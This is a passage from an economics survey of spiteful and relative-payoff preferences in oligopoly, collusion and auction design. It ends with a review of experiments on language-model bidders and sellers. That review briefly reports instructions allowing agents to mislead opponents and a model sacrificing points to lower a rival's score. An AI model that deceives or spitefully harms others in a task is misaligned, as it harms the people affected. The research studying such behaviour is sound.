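An owner can also change a manager's contract in secret. Once B has committed to an output of 3, A's most profitable output is 4.5, which would earn a profit of 20.25. A's owner would therefore like to announce an aggressive contract and then privately tell the manager to maximize profit. If B suspects this, the announcement has no effect. Koçkesen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they neglect this objection. Fershtman and Judd reply that firms seldom change their contracts, that managers would learn each other's incentives by competing repeatedly, and that each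 owner would want its own manager's contract to be known.

Repeated competition probably helps, but it also makes the preference less necessary. If B sees A produce 6 year after year, it will learn to produce 3 whatever A's reasons are. A patient selfish firm could build the same reputation by accepting a profit of 12 for a while to earn 18 later, so an output of 6 is weak evidence of spite.

### Survival in small and large populations

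Economists have often defended the assumption of profit maximization by arguing that firms that don't maximize profit go out of business. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) shows that this argument can fail when firms have market power. Suppose firm A raises its output from 4 to 6 and firm B doesn't react. A's profit falls from 16 to 12, but B's falls from 16 to 8. A is now less likely to survive than before, but more likely to survive than B. In W. D. Hamilton's terms, this is strong spite, since it harms both firms.

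This argument does not need B to know anything about A. As in contests of effort, though, it works only if A's success is measured mainly against the firm it harms. If A raises its output by a small amount ε, it loses ε² and its rival loses 4ε. Suppose there are N firms in separate two-firm markets, and a firm survives by doing better than the average of all the others. A then comes out ahead only if ε is less than

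4/(N − 1).

The limit is 4 with two firms, 1.33 with four and 0.002 with 2,000.

Koçkesen and colleagues compare this effect with strategic advantage. In Schaffer's argument, the other firms keep doing what was best before the spiteful one appeared, whereas Koçkesen and colleagues let everyone adjust to a new equilibrium. They find that spiteful players can have a strategic advantage only in games where spiteful selection is possible, but not necessarily in all such games.

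### Copying the most profitable firm

A market can become highly competitive even if no firm is spiteful or goes bankrupt. Vega-Redondo (1996) studies firms that copy whichever competitor did best and occasionally experiment. In the long run, these firms produce the competitive output, as though they had no influence on the price.

The example shows why. Both firms start at 4 and earn 16.

1. A tries 5. The margin falls to 3, so A earns 15 and B earns 12. B sees that A did better and copies it, after which both earn 10.
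2. A tries 6. The margin falls to 1, so A earns 6 and B earns 5. B copies A again, and both earn nothing.
3. A tries 7. The price is now below cost. A loses 7 and B loses only 6, so A goes back to 6.
4. A tries 5. The margin rises to 1, but A earns 5 while B earns 6, so A goes back to 6 again.

All the firms get the same price, so the largest one earns the most when the price is above cost and loses the most when it is below. Each firm looks at who did best and overlooks that everyone is doing worse. The result is the same as for two firms with α = 1. In *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998) point out that this holds for any number of firms if each maximizes its own profit minus the average profit of its competitors. In *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Schipper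 (2004) extends the imitation result to a wider class of games, including the exploitation of a shared resource.

The theorem assumes that firms have identical costs. In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) show that it fails if costs differ even slightly. A firm with lower costs can cut output slightly and still be the most profitable, so its competitors may copy reductions as well as increases. The market can then drift to any outcome in which all firms produce the same amount. In their experiments, though, the competitive outcome was still a good predictor.

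The outcome also depends on whether firms can give up imitation. In Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), *Evolving Rules*, firms switch between copying the most profitable competitor and choosing the best reply to what the others last produced. They judge each rule by the average profit it has earned in the past, so a firm may abandon imitation even while it earns more than a best-replying rival. Suppose firms A and B have imitated each other for years and earned nothing. B then switches to best replies, cuts its output to 3, and earns 9. A, still producing 6, now earns 18, but its long-run average from imitation is still close to zero, so it may switch too. Ding and colleagues find that the market can end up either with imitators at the competitive output or with best-repliers at the selfish equilibrium. If firms make mistakes in choosing rules as often as in choosing outputs, imitators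 can also settle at a range of other outputs.

### Experiments on imitation

In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1997), Huck, Normann and Oechssler report an experiment with 120 participants in Berlin. Groups of four ran competing firms for 40 periods, and the groups differed in what they knew. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. Total output is 49.5 if the firms collude, 79.2 in the selfish equilibrium and 99 if the price equals the unit cost.

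| What participants knew about the market | Could they see each rival's output and profit? | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs | No | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs | Yes | 91.6 |
| Nothing | No | 93.6 |
| That all firms faced the same stable conditions, and that higher output lowered the price | Yes | 96.4 |
| Nothing | Yes | 138.9 |

Participants who knew demand and costs produced significantly more when they could see how each rival was doing. The same was true of participants who knew nothing about the market, but those who could see how their rivals were doing lost money in almost every period. Huck and colleagues suspect that some of them did not understand the situation. The fourth row leaves out one group in which a single participant flooded the market.

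Individual choices support imitation less strongly. Of the 24 participants who had all the information, 16 moved significantly towards their most profitable reply, and only 6 towards the output of the most successful firm. A few committed imitators may have led the others to move in the same direction.

Suppose each participant maximized their own profit minus β times their rivals' average profit, so that β is the weight on relative profit. Total output would then be 396/(5 − β), which implies a β of about 0.20 for the first row of the table and 0.68 for the second. A fixed taste for beating others should have affected both groups, because participants in the first could work out their rivals' average profit from total output. The increase in β therefore suggests either that people imitated others or that seeing a richer rival made them more competitive, but we cannot tell which from total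 output.

The evidence from price competition is less clear. In their 1998 working paper, Huck and colleagues also had participants set prices for similar but not identical products. Over the last 20 periods, prices averaged 45.2 when participants knew only their rivals' average price and 41.3 when they saw each rival's results. Imitation theory predicts 31.8, and the selfish equilibrium is 39.25. They reported no significant difference between the two groups, but according to the abstract of the 2000 published version, more information leads to more competition.

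### Collusion

Firms can also use information about each other to keep prices high. If a cartel member can see what the others sell, it will notice cheating quickly. Huck and colleagues describe a Danish case in which the competition authority published individual concrete firms' prices to make the market more transparent, and prices rose by 15% to 20%.

Collusion is harder to sustain when firms care about relative profit. In the two-firm example, a cartel would have each firm produce 3 and earn 18. Suppose the firms agree to do this as long as neither cheats, and to return permanently to their equilibrium outputs if either does. The table shows how much utility a firm gains by cheating for one period and how much it loses in every later period. The last column gives the minimum weight a firm must place on next period's utility, relative to this period's, for the agreement to hold.

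| α of both firms | Gain from cheating once | Loss per later period | Minimum weight on the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 2.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 5.06 | 3.24 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 0 | 1 |

Mild spite makes cheating more tempting but also increases the loss when the cartel ends, so an α of 0.1 has little effect overall. At α = 1, no such agreement can survive, because the firms care only about the difference between their profits and have no common interest in a high price. A firm that cheats by raising its output to 6 still earns 18, while its rival's profit falls from 18 to 9. The later collapse of the cartel does not deter it, because a lead of zero is worth the same to it whether both firms earn 18 or both earn nothing.

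People in experiments seem to find that common interest if they have enough time. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran Cournot markets with two or three participants for 1,200 four-second periods. Participants saw everyone's output and profit but had no information about demand or costs. In the two-firm markets, each participant could earn 10 per period at the competitive output, 40 in the selfish equilibrium and up to 69 by colluding.

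For the first 50 periods, participants behaved much as imitation theory predicts, and the price came close to cost. Soon afterwards, they began to cut output and continued past the selfish equilibrium. Pairs eventually reached almost complete collusion, and groups of three often got a good part of the way there. Friedman and colleagues find that participants had stopped copying the most profitable firm and instead matched their rivals' average output. They also kept changing their own output in the same direction as long as their profit rose. Matching punished anyone who expanded and rewarded anyone who cut back, although participants never learned what their most profitable reply would have been. Most earlier experiments stopped at around 50 periods, so they may have recorded only the early, competitive phase.

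## Auction rules that remove the gain from spite

However large α is, spite changes a bidder's behavior only if her bid can affect a rival's payoff, as it can in every standard auction format. Some designers have therefore looked for rules under which a bidder cannot hurt her rivals, or can do so only by lowering her own payoff. Others accept that bidders are spiteful and study how much a seller can earn from their spite.

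### A bonus for every bidder

In the externality-robust auction of Bartling and Netzer, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. The seller also pays every bidder, whether she wins or loses, a bonus that depends only on her own bid. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, the bonus for a bid of b is

b(b − 1)/200.

A bid of 50 earns 12.25, a bid of 80 earns 31.6 and a bid of 100 earns 49.5. Each amount equals the average surplus that a selfish bidder whose value equals the bid would make in a second-price auction against a truthful rival. The seller in effect replaces an uncertain surplus with a fixed payment.

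Suppose A's value is 50 and B bids truthfully. If A bids 50, she gains nothing by winning, so she ends up with 12.25 whatever happens. If she bids 60, her bonus rises to 17.70, but she wins 59.5% of the time (counting a tie as half a win) and loses 10 whenever she does, which leaves 11.75 on average. A bid of 40 also leaves 11.75, because the smaller bonus outweighs the profit from winning. For any value v and bid b, her average payoff is

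[v(v − 1) − (v − b)²]/200,

which is largest when b = v.

B is equally well off whether he wins or loses, because he would pay exactly what the item is worth to him. His bonus depends only on his own bid. A can't change his payoff, so her best bid is the same at every α. The same is true of B's best bid when A is truthful. Truthful bidding is therefore an equilibrium whatever the two spite coefficients are, and the seller doesn't need to know them. The item goes to the bidder with the highest value, and the seller earns as much on average as in a second-price auction with selfish bidders.

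The bonus also solves the opposite problem. Firms that own shares in each other tend to underbid in second-price auctions because each gets part of the other's surplus. The bonus does not help a firm that suffers a fixed loss when a competitor wins, as in the patent example, because that loss does not depend on how much the competitor gains in the auction.

John Riley and William Samuelson had already described this format in 1981, under the name "Santa Claus auction", to illustrate revenue equivalence. According to Bartling and Netzer, Riley and Samuelson did not examine how it performs when bidders care about each other's payoffs.

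### The laboratory result

In Zurich, 70 participants bid against each other in the new format for 24 rounds. Their bids averaged 0.4 points below value, which was not significantly different from truthful bidding. Bids in the second-price auction averaged 5.1 points above value. Another 68 participants used the new format against a computer and bid 0.08 points above value on average.

Spite probably explains only part of this improvement. The new format lowered overbidding by 5.5 points, while replacing human opponents with a computer in the second-price auction lowered it by only 3.2 points. Perhaps bidders are more careful about raising their bids when they must pay their own bid rather than someone else's.

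Bidders also made many errors that the averages don't show. Individual bids were more widely scattered in the new format than in the second-price auction. The bidder with the higher value won about as often, 90.1% of the time in the new format and 89.3% in the second-price auction. The seller earned 34.0 points per auction instead of 38.0, an only marginally significant difference, so a seller who cares only about revenue would have little reason to switch.

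Scattered bids also weaken the protection against spite. If B values the item at 80 but bids 60, he makes a profit of 20 when he wins, and A can take that away by outbidding him.

### What the bonus auction requires

Bartling and Netzer suggest that bids were more scattered because truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. Truthful bidding is A's best choice only if she expects B to be truthful. If her value is 50 and she expects B to bid half his value, her best bid is about 33.

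The seller must also know how values are distributed, since the bonus has to match each bidder's chance of winning. Suppose he uses the schedule above, but values are spread evenly only up to 50. High bids then win more often than he expects, so the bonus is too small to make up for paying one's full value. In equilibrium, selfish bidders would bid about 59% of their values, so winners would make a profit and spite would affect the bids again.

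The bonuses can exceed the price, although this cannot happen when values are uniformly distributed. In that case, if two bidders both have a value of 100, for example, the seller collects 100 and pays out 99. But suppose that values of 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. A bidder with a value of 3 could bid low and still expect to win, so the seller has to offer a bonus of 1.7 to make her bid truthfully. If both bidders have a value of 3, the seller collects 3 and pays out 3.4.

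### Fixed prices in a fixed order

Aradhye and colleagues look for rules that work whatever the distribution of values. Their bidders have only the mild, lexicographic form of spite, and bidders may pay the seller but never receive money from him. For the sale of a single item, they impose three conditions:

- **Individual rationality.** A truthful bidder never ends up worse off than if she had stayed away, whatever the others bid.
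- **Incentive compatibility.** For every combination of values, no bidder can gain by being the only one to bid untruthfully. She would therefore not regret her bid even after learning everyone's value.
- **Immunity to spite.** No bidder can hurt a rival at no cost to herself by bidding untruthfully, unless she also helps another rival.

They prove that only threshold mechanisms meet all three. Before seeing any bids, the seller puts the bidders in order and sets a price for each. He then offers the item to each bidder in turn, and the first to accept gets it at her price.

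Suppose A and B again value the item at 5 and 10, and the seller offers it to A at 7.5 and then to B at 6. A declines, and B buys for 6. A cannot make B pay more. She can keep the item from him only by buying it at a loss of 2.5, which a mildly spiteful bidder will not accept.

It is fairly easy to see that such offers meet the conditions. Most of the proof shows that nothing else does:

1. Given the others' bids, a winner's price cannot depend on her own bid. Otherwise she would choose whichever winning bid cost her least.
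2. Her price cannot depend on the others' bids either. Suppose B pays 6 against one set of rival bids and 8 against another, and change the first set into the second one bid at a time. The proof shows that one of the bidders could harm another at no cost to herself, by making one of these changes or reversing it. Each bidder must therefore have a single fixed price.
3. If at least one bidder bids above her price, the winner depends only on who has bid at least their price, not on how much more they bid. Otherwise some bidder could deprive the winner of the item at no cost to herself.
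4. This determines the order. The bidder who wins when everyone bids above their price comes first. If she drops below her price, the new winner comes second, and so on.

The third condition allows a bidder's change to hurt one rival while helping another. Aradhye and colleagues therefore first prove the theorem under a stricter condition that also forbids this, then show that any individually rational rule that meets the original conditions meets the stricter one.

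### Why fairness and efficiency rule out a sale

The theorem is discouraging for a seller who wants an anonymous rule, one that treats bidders alike whatever their names. If two bidders are both willing to pay their prices, one of them has to come first in the order, so swapping their bids would not swap their treatment. The only anonymous threshold mechanism therefore sets every price so high that nobody can buy.

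Requiring efficiency also leaves only the rule that never sells the item. If A can buy at 7.5 and her value is 8, she gets the item even if B's value is 10, and any finite price creates a case like this. Never selling counts as efficient because Aradhye and colleagues call a rule efficient if no loser bids more than the winner, which is trivially true when there is no winner. If efficiency instead means that the bidder with the highest value gets the item, no rule meets all the conditions.

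The anonymity result matters less in practice because it covers only deterministic rules. A seller could set the same price for everyone and draw the bidders' order by lot. Each possible order still gives a threshold mechanism, and every bidder is equally likely to come first.

The loss of efficiency is harder to avoid. With two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 12, the most efficient prices are 6 for the first bidder and zero for the second, and they lose 6.25% of the attainable value. A second-price auction between a selfish bidder and one with α = 1 loses the same share. The prices that maximize revenue, 7.5 and 6, lose about 19%, mostly because the item often goes unsold.

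The table compares average revenue from the best threshold prices with revenue from a second-price auction without a minimum price. The threshold figures apply Aradhye and colleagues' formula for uniform values to the range from 0 to 12.

| Number of bidders | Threshold mechanism | Second-price, α = 0 | Second-price, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.69 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 7.21 | 8.00 | 8.33 |
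| 10 | 8.90 | 9.82 | 10.00 |

With five or ten bidders, the seller gives up about a tenth of his revenue even if the bidders are selfish. This loss shrinks toward zero as the number of bidders grows, because he can set every price close to 12 and still expect somebody to accept.

Fixed prices also do not stop a spiteful bidder from buying at a loss to keep the item from her rival, although she cannot raise his price. If A declines the item at 7.5, B can buy it for 6 and will make an average surplus of 1.5. A selfish A accepts if her value is at least 7.5, but this minimum falls to 7.35 with α = 0.1 and to 6 with α = 1.

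For several identical items, a similar rule works if each extra item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. In the earlier two-licence example, A and B each value a first licence at 10 and a second at 4. If the seller lets each buy as many as they want at 5 apiece, both buy one, and neither can change what the other pays. When the items differ, a bidder who is indifferent between two of them can spitefully take the one her rival prefers. Aradhye and colleagues leave open which rules would prevent this in general.

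### Payoffs after the fact and on average

The bonus auction is anonymous and efficient, and spite does not change its equilibrium. This does not contradict the theorem, because the auction pays losers, which Aradhye and colleagues do not allow, and because truthful bidding maximizes a bidder's payoff only on average over her rival's possible values.

Suppose A bids her value of 50, then learns that B has bid 80. She wishes she had bid 79, because she would still have lost but would have received a bonus of 30.81 instead of 12.25. If B has bid only 30, she wishes she had bid 31, because she would have won with a profit of 19 and a bonus of 4.65, or 23.65 in total. Because she doesn't know B's bid when she chooses her own, her best bid is still 50.

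The bonus auction therefore suits bidders who know little about each other. Telecom companies that have competed for years may have a good idea of each other's values, and they could then profit from untruthful bids in a bonus auction, but not under fixed prices.

### Making untruthful bids expensive

A seller can also leave bidders some power to hurt each other but make them lose some of their own payoff when they use it. *Approaching Utopia* (Fiat, Karlin and colleagues, 2012) uses strongly truthful mechanisms, in which a bidder loses more the further her bid is from her value. For one bidder with a value between 0 and 12, the strongest such penalty comes from offering the item at a random price drawn uniformly from that range. If she misstates her value by d, she loses d²/24 on average.

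Suppose the seller holds a second-price auction nine times out of ten. The rest of the time, he picks one of the two bidders at random and sells to her if her bid is above a random price. The bidders don't know in advance which will happen. Even if A is sure that B will outbid her, overbidding by d costs her d²/480 on average and gains her 0.9αd by raising B's price. Her best overbid is 216α. At α = 0.001 this is about 0.2, but at α = 0.1 it is more than the range of values, so the penalty does not restrain her at all.

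Fiat and colleagues admit that their method needs spite to stay below a known and very small limit. Chen and Micali (2016) point out in *Auction Revenue in the General Spiteful-Utility Model* that this limit also shrinks with roughly the cube of the number of bidders. Second-price experiments suggest spite coefficients of around 0.1, which are much too large for the method.

### Using spite to raise revenue

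Tang and Sandholm derive the auction that earns the seller the most from spiteful bidders, rather than trying to discourage spite. They extend a result that Roger Myerson published in 1981. Myerson gives each bidder a "virtual valuation", which is her value minus an allowance for the surplus the seller must leave to bidders to keep them truthful. If values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 12, a bidder with value v has a virtual valuation of 2v − 12. The seller chooses the bidder with the highest virtual valuation and keeps the item if none is positive, so in this example he sells only to someone whose value is above 6.

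Tang and Sandholm redefine virtual valuation to allow for spite. In their auction, bidders pay when the seller keeps the item, and losers sometimes receive money when a rival wins. These unusual payments seem to match a spiteful bidder's feelings about the outcome, since she is glad when no rival wins and suffers when one does. Bartling and Netzer agree that a seller who knows exactly how bidders care about each other can earn more with a tailored auction, but they designed their own auction for sellers who don't know this.

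Chen and Micali show how much a seller could in theory earn from knowing one fact about spite. Suppose the seller knows that A's spite coefficient towards B is at least 0.1. He asks both whether they want to take part and announces the following payments.

| A's choice | B's choice | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | In | −101 | 0.50 |
| Out | In | 0 | 1,020 |
| In | Out | 1 | 0 |
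| Out | Out | 0 | 0 |

B does better by joining, whatever A does. If A's α is 0.1 and she stays out, B's payoff of 1,020 lowers her utility by 102, so she prefers to join and pay 101. Joining is strictly dominant for both, and the seller collects 100.50 without selling anything. He can collect any amount by making the payments larger.

This works only if A believes that the seller would pay B 1,020, and Chen and Micali warn against taking the credibility of such a threat for granted. The seller also has to be right about α. If α is really 0.05, B's gain lowers A's utility by only 51, so A stays out and the seller owes B 1,020. The argument also assumes that a person's spite grows in proportion to the money at stake, which laboratory experiments with small payments cannot confirm.

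A seller who knows nothing about the bidders' spite may have to use a standard auction. Chen and Micali work out what a second-price auction guarantees, assuming only that bidders avoid weakly dominated bids, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. When A and B know that their values are 5 and 10 and both have α = 0.1, B has no good reason to bid below about 9.5. Once A realizes this, she can safely bid up to 9.5, and bidding less would only save B money. The resulting price is the highest of the possible equilibrium prices that Sharma and Sandholm found.

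The guarantee is much weaker when bidders know only the distribution of each other's values. Suppose nine bidders have values uniform between 0 and 100 and α = 0.5. A bidder with a value of 80 might let a rival win at 75 if she thinks his bid reveals nothing about his value. She would give up a surplus of 5, but she would expect him to lose 25, since the average value is 50, and that loss is worth 12.5 to her. She might therefore bid as low as 70. The auction guarantees average revenue of only 70, compared with 80 from selfish bidders and 85 in the equilibrium that Morgan and colleagues derive. In the worst case, the guarantee falls to half of what selfish bidders would pay.

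## How AI bidders and sellers behave in tests

An AI agent can bid or set prices without aiming to raise or lower its rivals' profits. In most published tests, researchers tell the agent to maximize its own profit. If such an agent bids above an item's value, it may have misunderstood the rules rather than tried to lower its rivals' profits.

### How an agent could acquire a relative-payoff objective

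The simplest way for an operator to give an agent a relative-payoff objective is to tell it to finish ahead of its rivals, but instructions that sound competitive often set a different goal. In one game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players each divide 20 tokens between a private account and a shared pot. The competitive version of the prompt calls the other players rivals and describes everyone as competing "to earn the most tokens for yourself", which could mean earning more than the others. But it ends with an instruction to maximize the agent's own earnings. A single round could not reveal the difference anyway, because a selfish player and a spiteful one would both keep everything. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so a contributor loses 0.6 and gives each rival 0.4.

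Evaluating agents by rank can have the same effect as an instruction, but only if the agents can affect each other's results. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a trading agent and keeps the one that earns the most. A version can improve its rank by reducing the others' profits if all ten trade in the same market, but not if each trades separately against the same opponents.

Training can also favor relative payoffs when agents copy whoever did best. *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) showed this with two versions of a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a pool of candidate strategies, here output levels. It copies the more profitable ones, recombines them, and occasionally changes one at random.

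In Vriend's individual learning, each firm has its own pool of strategies and learns from its own profits. In social learning, all firms share one pool, so a strategy spreads if it earns more than other firms' strategies. Vriend found that individual learning led to the selfish Cournot output and social learning to the competitive output, according to *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning* (Vallee and Yildizoglu, 2007).

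In the earlier two-firm example, A raised its output from 4 to 5, which cut its own profit from 16 to 15 and B's profit to 12. With individual learning, A compares 15 with the 16 it earned before and goes back to 4. With social learning, the algorithm compares A's 15 with B's 12, so an output of 5 spreads even though neither firm has a goal that involves its rival.

Researchers dispute half of this result. *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model* (Arifovic and Maschek, 2006) points out that Arifovic had earlier found competitive output with both kinds of learning. According to Vallee and Yildizoglu, the critics question how Vriend implemented the algorithm and what costs he gave the firms. In their own analysis, Vallee and Yildizoglu find that individual learning can lead to the Cournot output under some conditions, but that social learning cannot.

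Even the result for social learning depends on what else firms can do. In a four-firm example by Ding and colleagues, where firms can also switch to best replies, copying can sustain even the collusive output of 10 per firm, compared with 15 in the selfish equilibrium and 18 in the competitive one. *Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games* (2009) lets firms share strategies to help them reach the selfish equilibrium. Sharing strategies is therefore not enough to produce spiteful behavior, which also depends on how the algorithm decides which strategies to keep.

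A developer could reproduce Vriend's social learning in language models by running several agents in one market and training the next version on the top earner's decisions.

### Bids in first-price and second-price auctions

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in three-bidder auctions. Each model bid against copies of itself, with private values spread evenly from $0 to $49. Every bidder was instructed to maximize its expected profit.

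The table covers 87 to 285 bids per model in each format. The average error is a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The theoretical bid is the bidder's value in the second-price auction and two-thirds of that value in the first-price auction. The shares exclude bids within 2% of the theoretical bid. The human figures come from published experiments and are partly reconstructed.

| Bidder | Second-price: average error | Second-price: share of errors above value | First-price: average error | First-price: share of errors above equilibrium |
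|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.6% | 92% | 24.8% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 19% | 27.6% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | About two-thirds | 24.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 0% | 27.1% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | Only one error | 0.1% | No errors |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 6% | 38.2% | 18% |

About 13% of GPT-4o's second-price bids were more than 2% above value, while 67% of bids in the human experiment were above value. Three of the five models mostly bid too little.

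The second-price bids rule out spite as the main cause of the high first-price bids. Claude 3.5 Haiku bid about 83% of its value in the first-price auction. Under the formula of Morgan and colleagues, this would require an α of about 1.4, which would produce an average overbid of $9 in the second-price auction. In a separate set of second-price auctions, Claude's bids averaged only about 50 cents above value. Gemini overbid in the first-price auction but never by more than 2% in the second-price auction. A bidder that shades its bid a little in every auction would bid too high in the first-price auction, where it should shade more, and too low in the second-price auction, where it should not shade at all.

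Claude's overbids also depended on wording. When Shah and colleagues described the same second-price auction as an automatic clock, with each bid setting the price at which the bidder would drop out, Claude's average bid fell from about 2% above value to 4% below it. A stable preference for hurting rivals would not explain the change, because the new description didn't affect how much a higher bid would cost a rival.

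GPT-5-mini gives the clearest evidence against spite. Its bids in second-price auctions were off by about 5 cents on average. Even if all of that error were spiteful overbidding, α would be only about 0.002. But the model had been told to maximize its own profit, so this result is little evidence of how it would bid if told to beat its rivals.

### The reasons models give

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) collected 21,990 short plans that models wrote before acting in auctions. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open model Gemma 3 27B, again with three bidders and values up to $49. In the second-price auction, all four models bid below value on average, by between $0.50 (Claude) and $5.30 (Gemma).

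The most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction, but in a second-price auction it only reduces the chance of winning. Keeping a margin was the main reason in 63% of Gemini's second-price plans, 38% of GPT-4o's and 37% of Claude's. Gemma more often bid low to avoid overpaying. When a plan included an amount, the bid almost always matched it.

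When Zhu and colleagues told models that their bid determined whether they won but not what they paid, the average error in their bids fell from $3.20 to $1.95. An explanation of what happens after a win and after a loss reduced it to $1.29. These improvements are good evidence that the models had misunderstood the rules, since a spiteful bidder that already understood them would have no reason to change its bid. However, the models rarely repeated the explanation in their plans, so the plans don't fully show what caused the bids.

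When Zhu and colleagues told Claude to be risk-seeking, its bids averaged $8.40 above value, even though risk attitudes do not change the best bid in this auction. The instruction did not ask Claude to harm anyone, but an observer who saw only the average bid could mistake Claude for a bidder with an α of about 1.1.

The analysis of the plans could easily have missed spite, because none of the 18 features Zhu and colleagues searched for identifies a wish to make a rival pay more. The features included aggressive language, speculation about opponents and an intention to bid above value. *InfoBid* (2025) also finds that its second-price bidders did not explicitly reason about competitors, but the experiment gave them information about their own values rather than their rivals'.

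These four models are no longer a good guide to how the best available models bid. Zhu and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that the more capable ones already bid close to truthfully. About 45% of the newer models' plans explained why a truthful bid was safe, compared with 2.7% for the original four.

Small models can overbid even when no rival has anything to lose. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 648 choices each, in scenarios based on eBay prices. The models were given a value, a menu of bids and the chance of winning with each bid. The winner would pay its bid, and the instructions defined the goal as the bidder's own expected profit. When the researchers limited reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of text), the models' wrong answers tended toward the highest bid and cost them 7%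 to 17% of the available surplus. Five of the models recovered most or all of the loss when they could reason for longer. Because the rivals existed only as a list of probabilities, the high bids were mistakes rather than spite.

### Selling for profit and selling to win

In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models in a simulated market called Bazaar. One model at a time competed with three rule-based sellers for 24 customers over about 79 rounds. Each seller offered a product design and a price, and each customer chose the best offer. The researchers told the models to maximize total profit. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten runs except where noted.

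| Model and reasoning setting | Total profit | Sales won | Profit per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extra high | $2,976 | 67.8% | $2.39 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high (three runs) | $2,693 | 77.4% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | $2,614 | 77.9% | $1.83 |
| GPT-5.5, high | $1,705 | 77.4% | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.4, none | $266 | 36.2% | $0.40 |

The two GPT-5.5 rows show the same share of sales, but the model earned almost $1,000 more in one setting than in the other. Across models, profit followed the margin on each sale more closely than the number of sales. A developer who rewarded only wins would score the two settings equally and could end up encouraging prices close to cost.

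A low price in Bazaar is weak evidence of spite. The models did not know what customers were willing to pay, so they could easily undercharge by mistake. Thompson sampling, a simple algorithm that learned only from wins and losses, earned $1,426, more than 9 of the 21 model settings did. Bazaar also forbids prices below cost, so no seller could take a loss to keep a customer from a rival. Ahmed and colleagues rank the models by profit, but the models never compete with each other, so none can improve its rank by hurting another.

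Instructions can encourage undercutting without giving an agent a relative goal. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) uses three sets of instructions. One tells the agent to choose prices that perform well for its own product, and the other two make long-run profit the top priority. One of those two also permits aggressive experiments and includes a hint that pricing below a competitor usually sells more units. An agent that cuts its price after reading this may be following the hint.

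### Cooperation and punishment in repeated games

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested Gemini Pro agents in a game where they bid for shares of a resource and in a Cournot market where they chose output. In the resource game, each agent pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids, so the payoffs are the same as in the lottery contest described earlier. With two agents and a resource worth 2 to each, selfish agents would bid 0.5 and earn 0.5, while agents that care only about the difference in payoffs would bid 1 and earn nothing.

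The instructions made a large difference. Agents told to maximize their payoff in the current round settled at the selfish equilibrium. Others were told to maximize their total payoff over ten rounds and that everyone would benefit from lower bids. In one run, an agent cut its bid to 0.1 and kept it there, reasoning that both would earn 0.9 if the other did the same. This is the opposite of spiteful bidding, but the instructions had recommended bidding low as a signal, matching a rival that cooperated, and punishing one that did not.

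*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also varies the agents' instructions, in repeated games where agents submit programs that their opponents can read. All three versions tell the agent to maximize its own final score, and none rewards a lower score for the opponent. The cooperative version rules out harming the opponent's performance, while the deceptive one allows the agent to mislead its opponent when that helps its own score.

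Some methods for measuring preferences cannot detect spite. In Yao and colleagues' model, the weight an agent places on other players' payoffs can fall to zero after a hostile move but cannot become negative. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) limits the weight on a partner's payoff to between 0 and 1. It also allows a preference for unequal payoffs, but this treats being ahead and being behind alike. An agent with this preference, unlike a spiteful one, would be pleased to see a richer partner pull further ahead.

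The closest example of spite is a game in *neuralFOMO* (2025) in which the model Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score. *neuralFOMO* calls this choice spite-driven, but Qwen had cooperated until its opponent made an aggressive move, so it may have been retaliating. The example comes from a single transcript, and the game was not an auction.

Punishment experiments have a similar problem. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model gives 50 points to a partner who gives nothing back, and can then spend 6 points to take 30 from the partner. An agent with an α above 0.2 would do this regardless of how the partner had behaved, while an agent that punishes only selfishness would leave a generous partner alone. To tell these agents apart, researchers would need to offer the same choice after the partner had given points.

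In *Outraged AI* (2025), the model has no personal grievance. It watches someone divide 30 points with another person and can spend up to 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The paper interprets this punishment as enforcing fairness. But a divider who keeps more also has more to lose. If punishment takes 4 points, an observer with α = 0.2 would punish someone who kept 25 but not someone who kept 15, even if it had no interest in fairness. Having a computer choose some of the divisions at random would help separate concern for fairness from spite.

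### A test that would isolate spite

None of these auction experiments gives a bidder the explicit goal of earning more profit than a rival, shows it a rival's value in a second-price auction, or compares a rival that earns money with one that earns nothing. A single test could do all three, using methods that have already worked with people.

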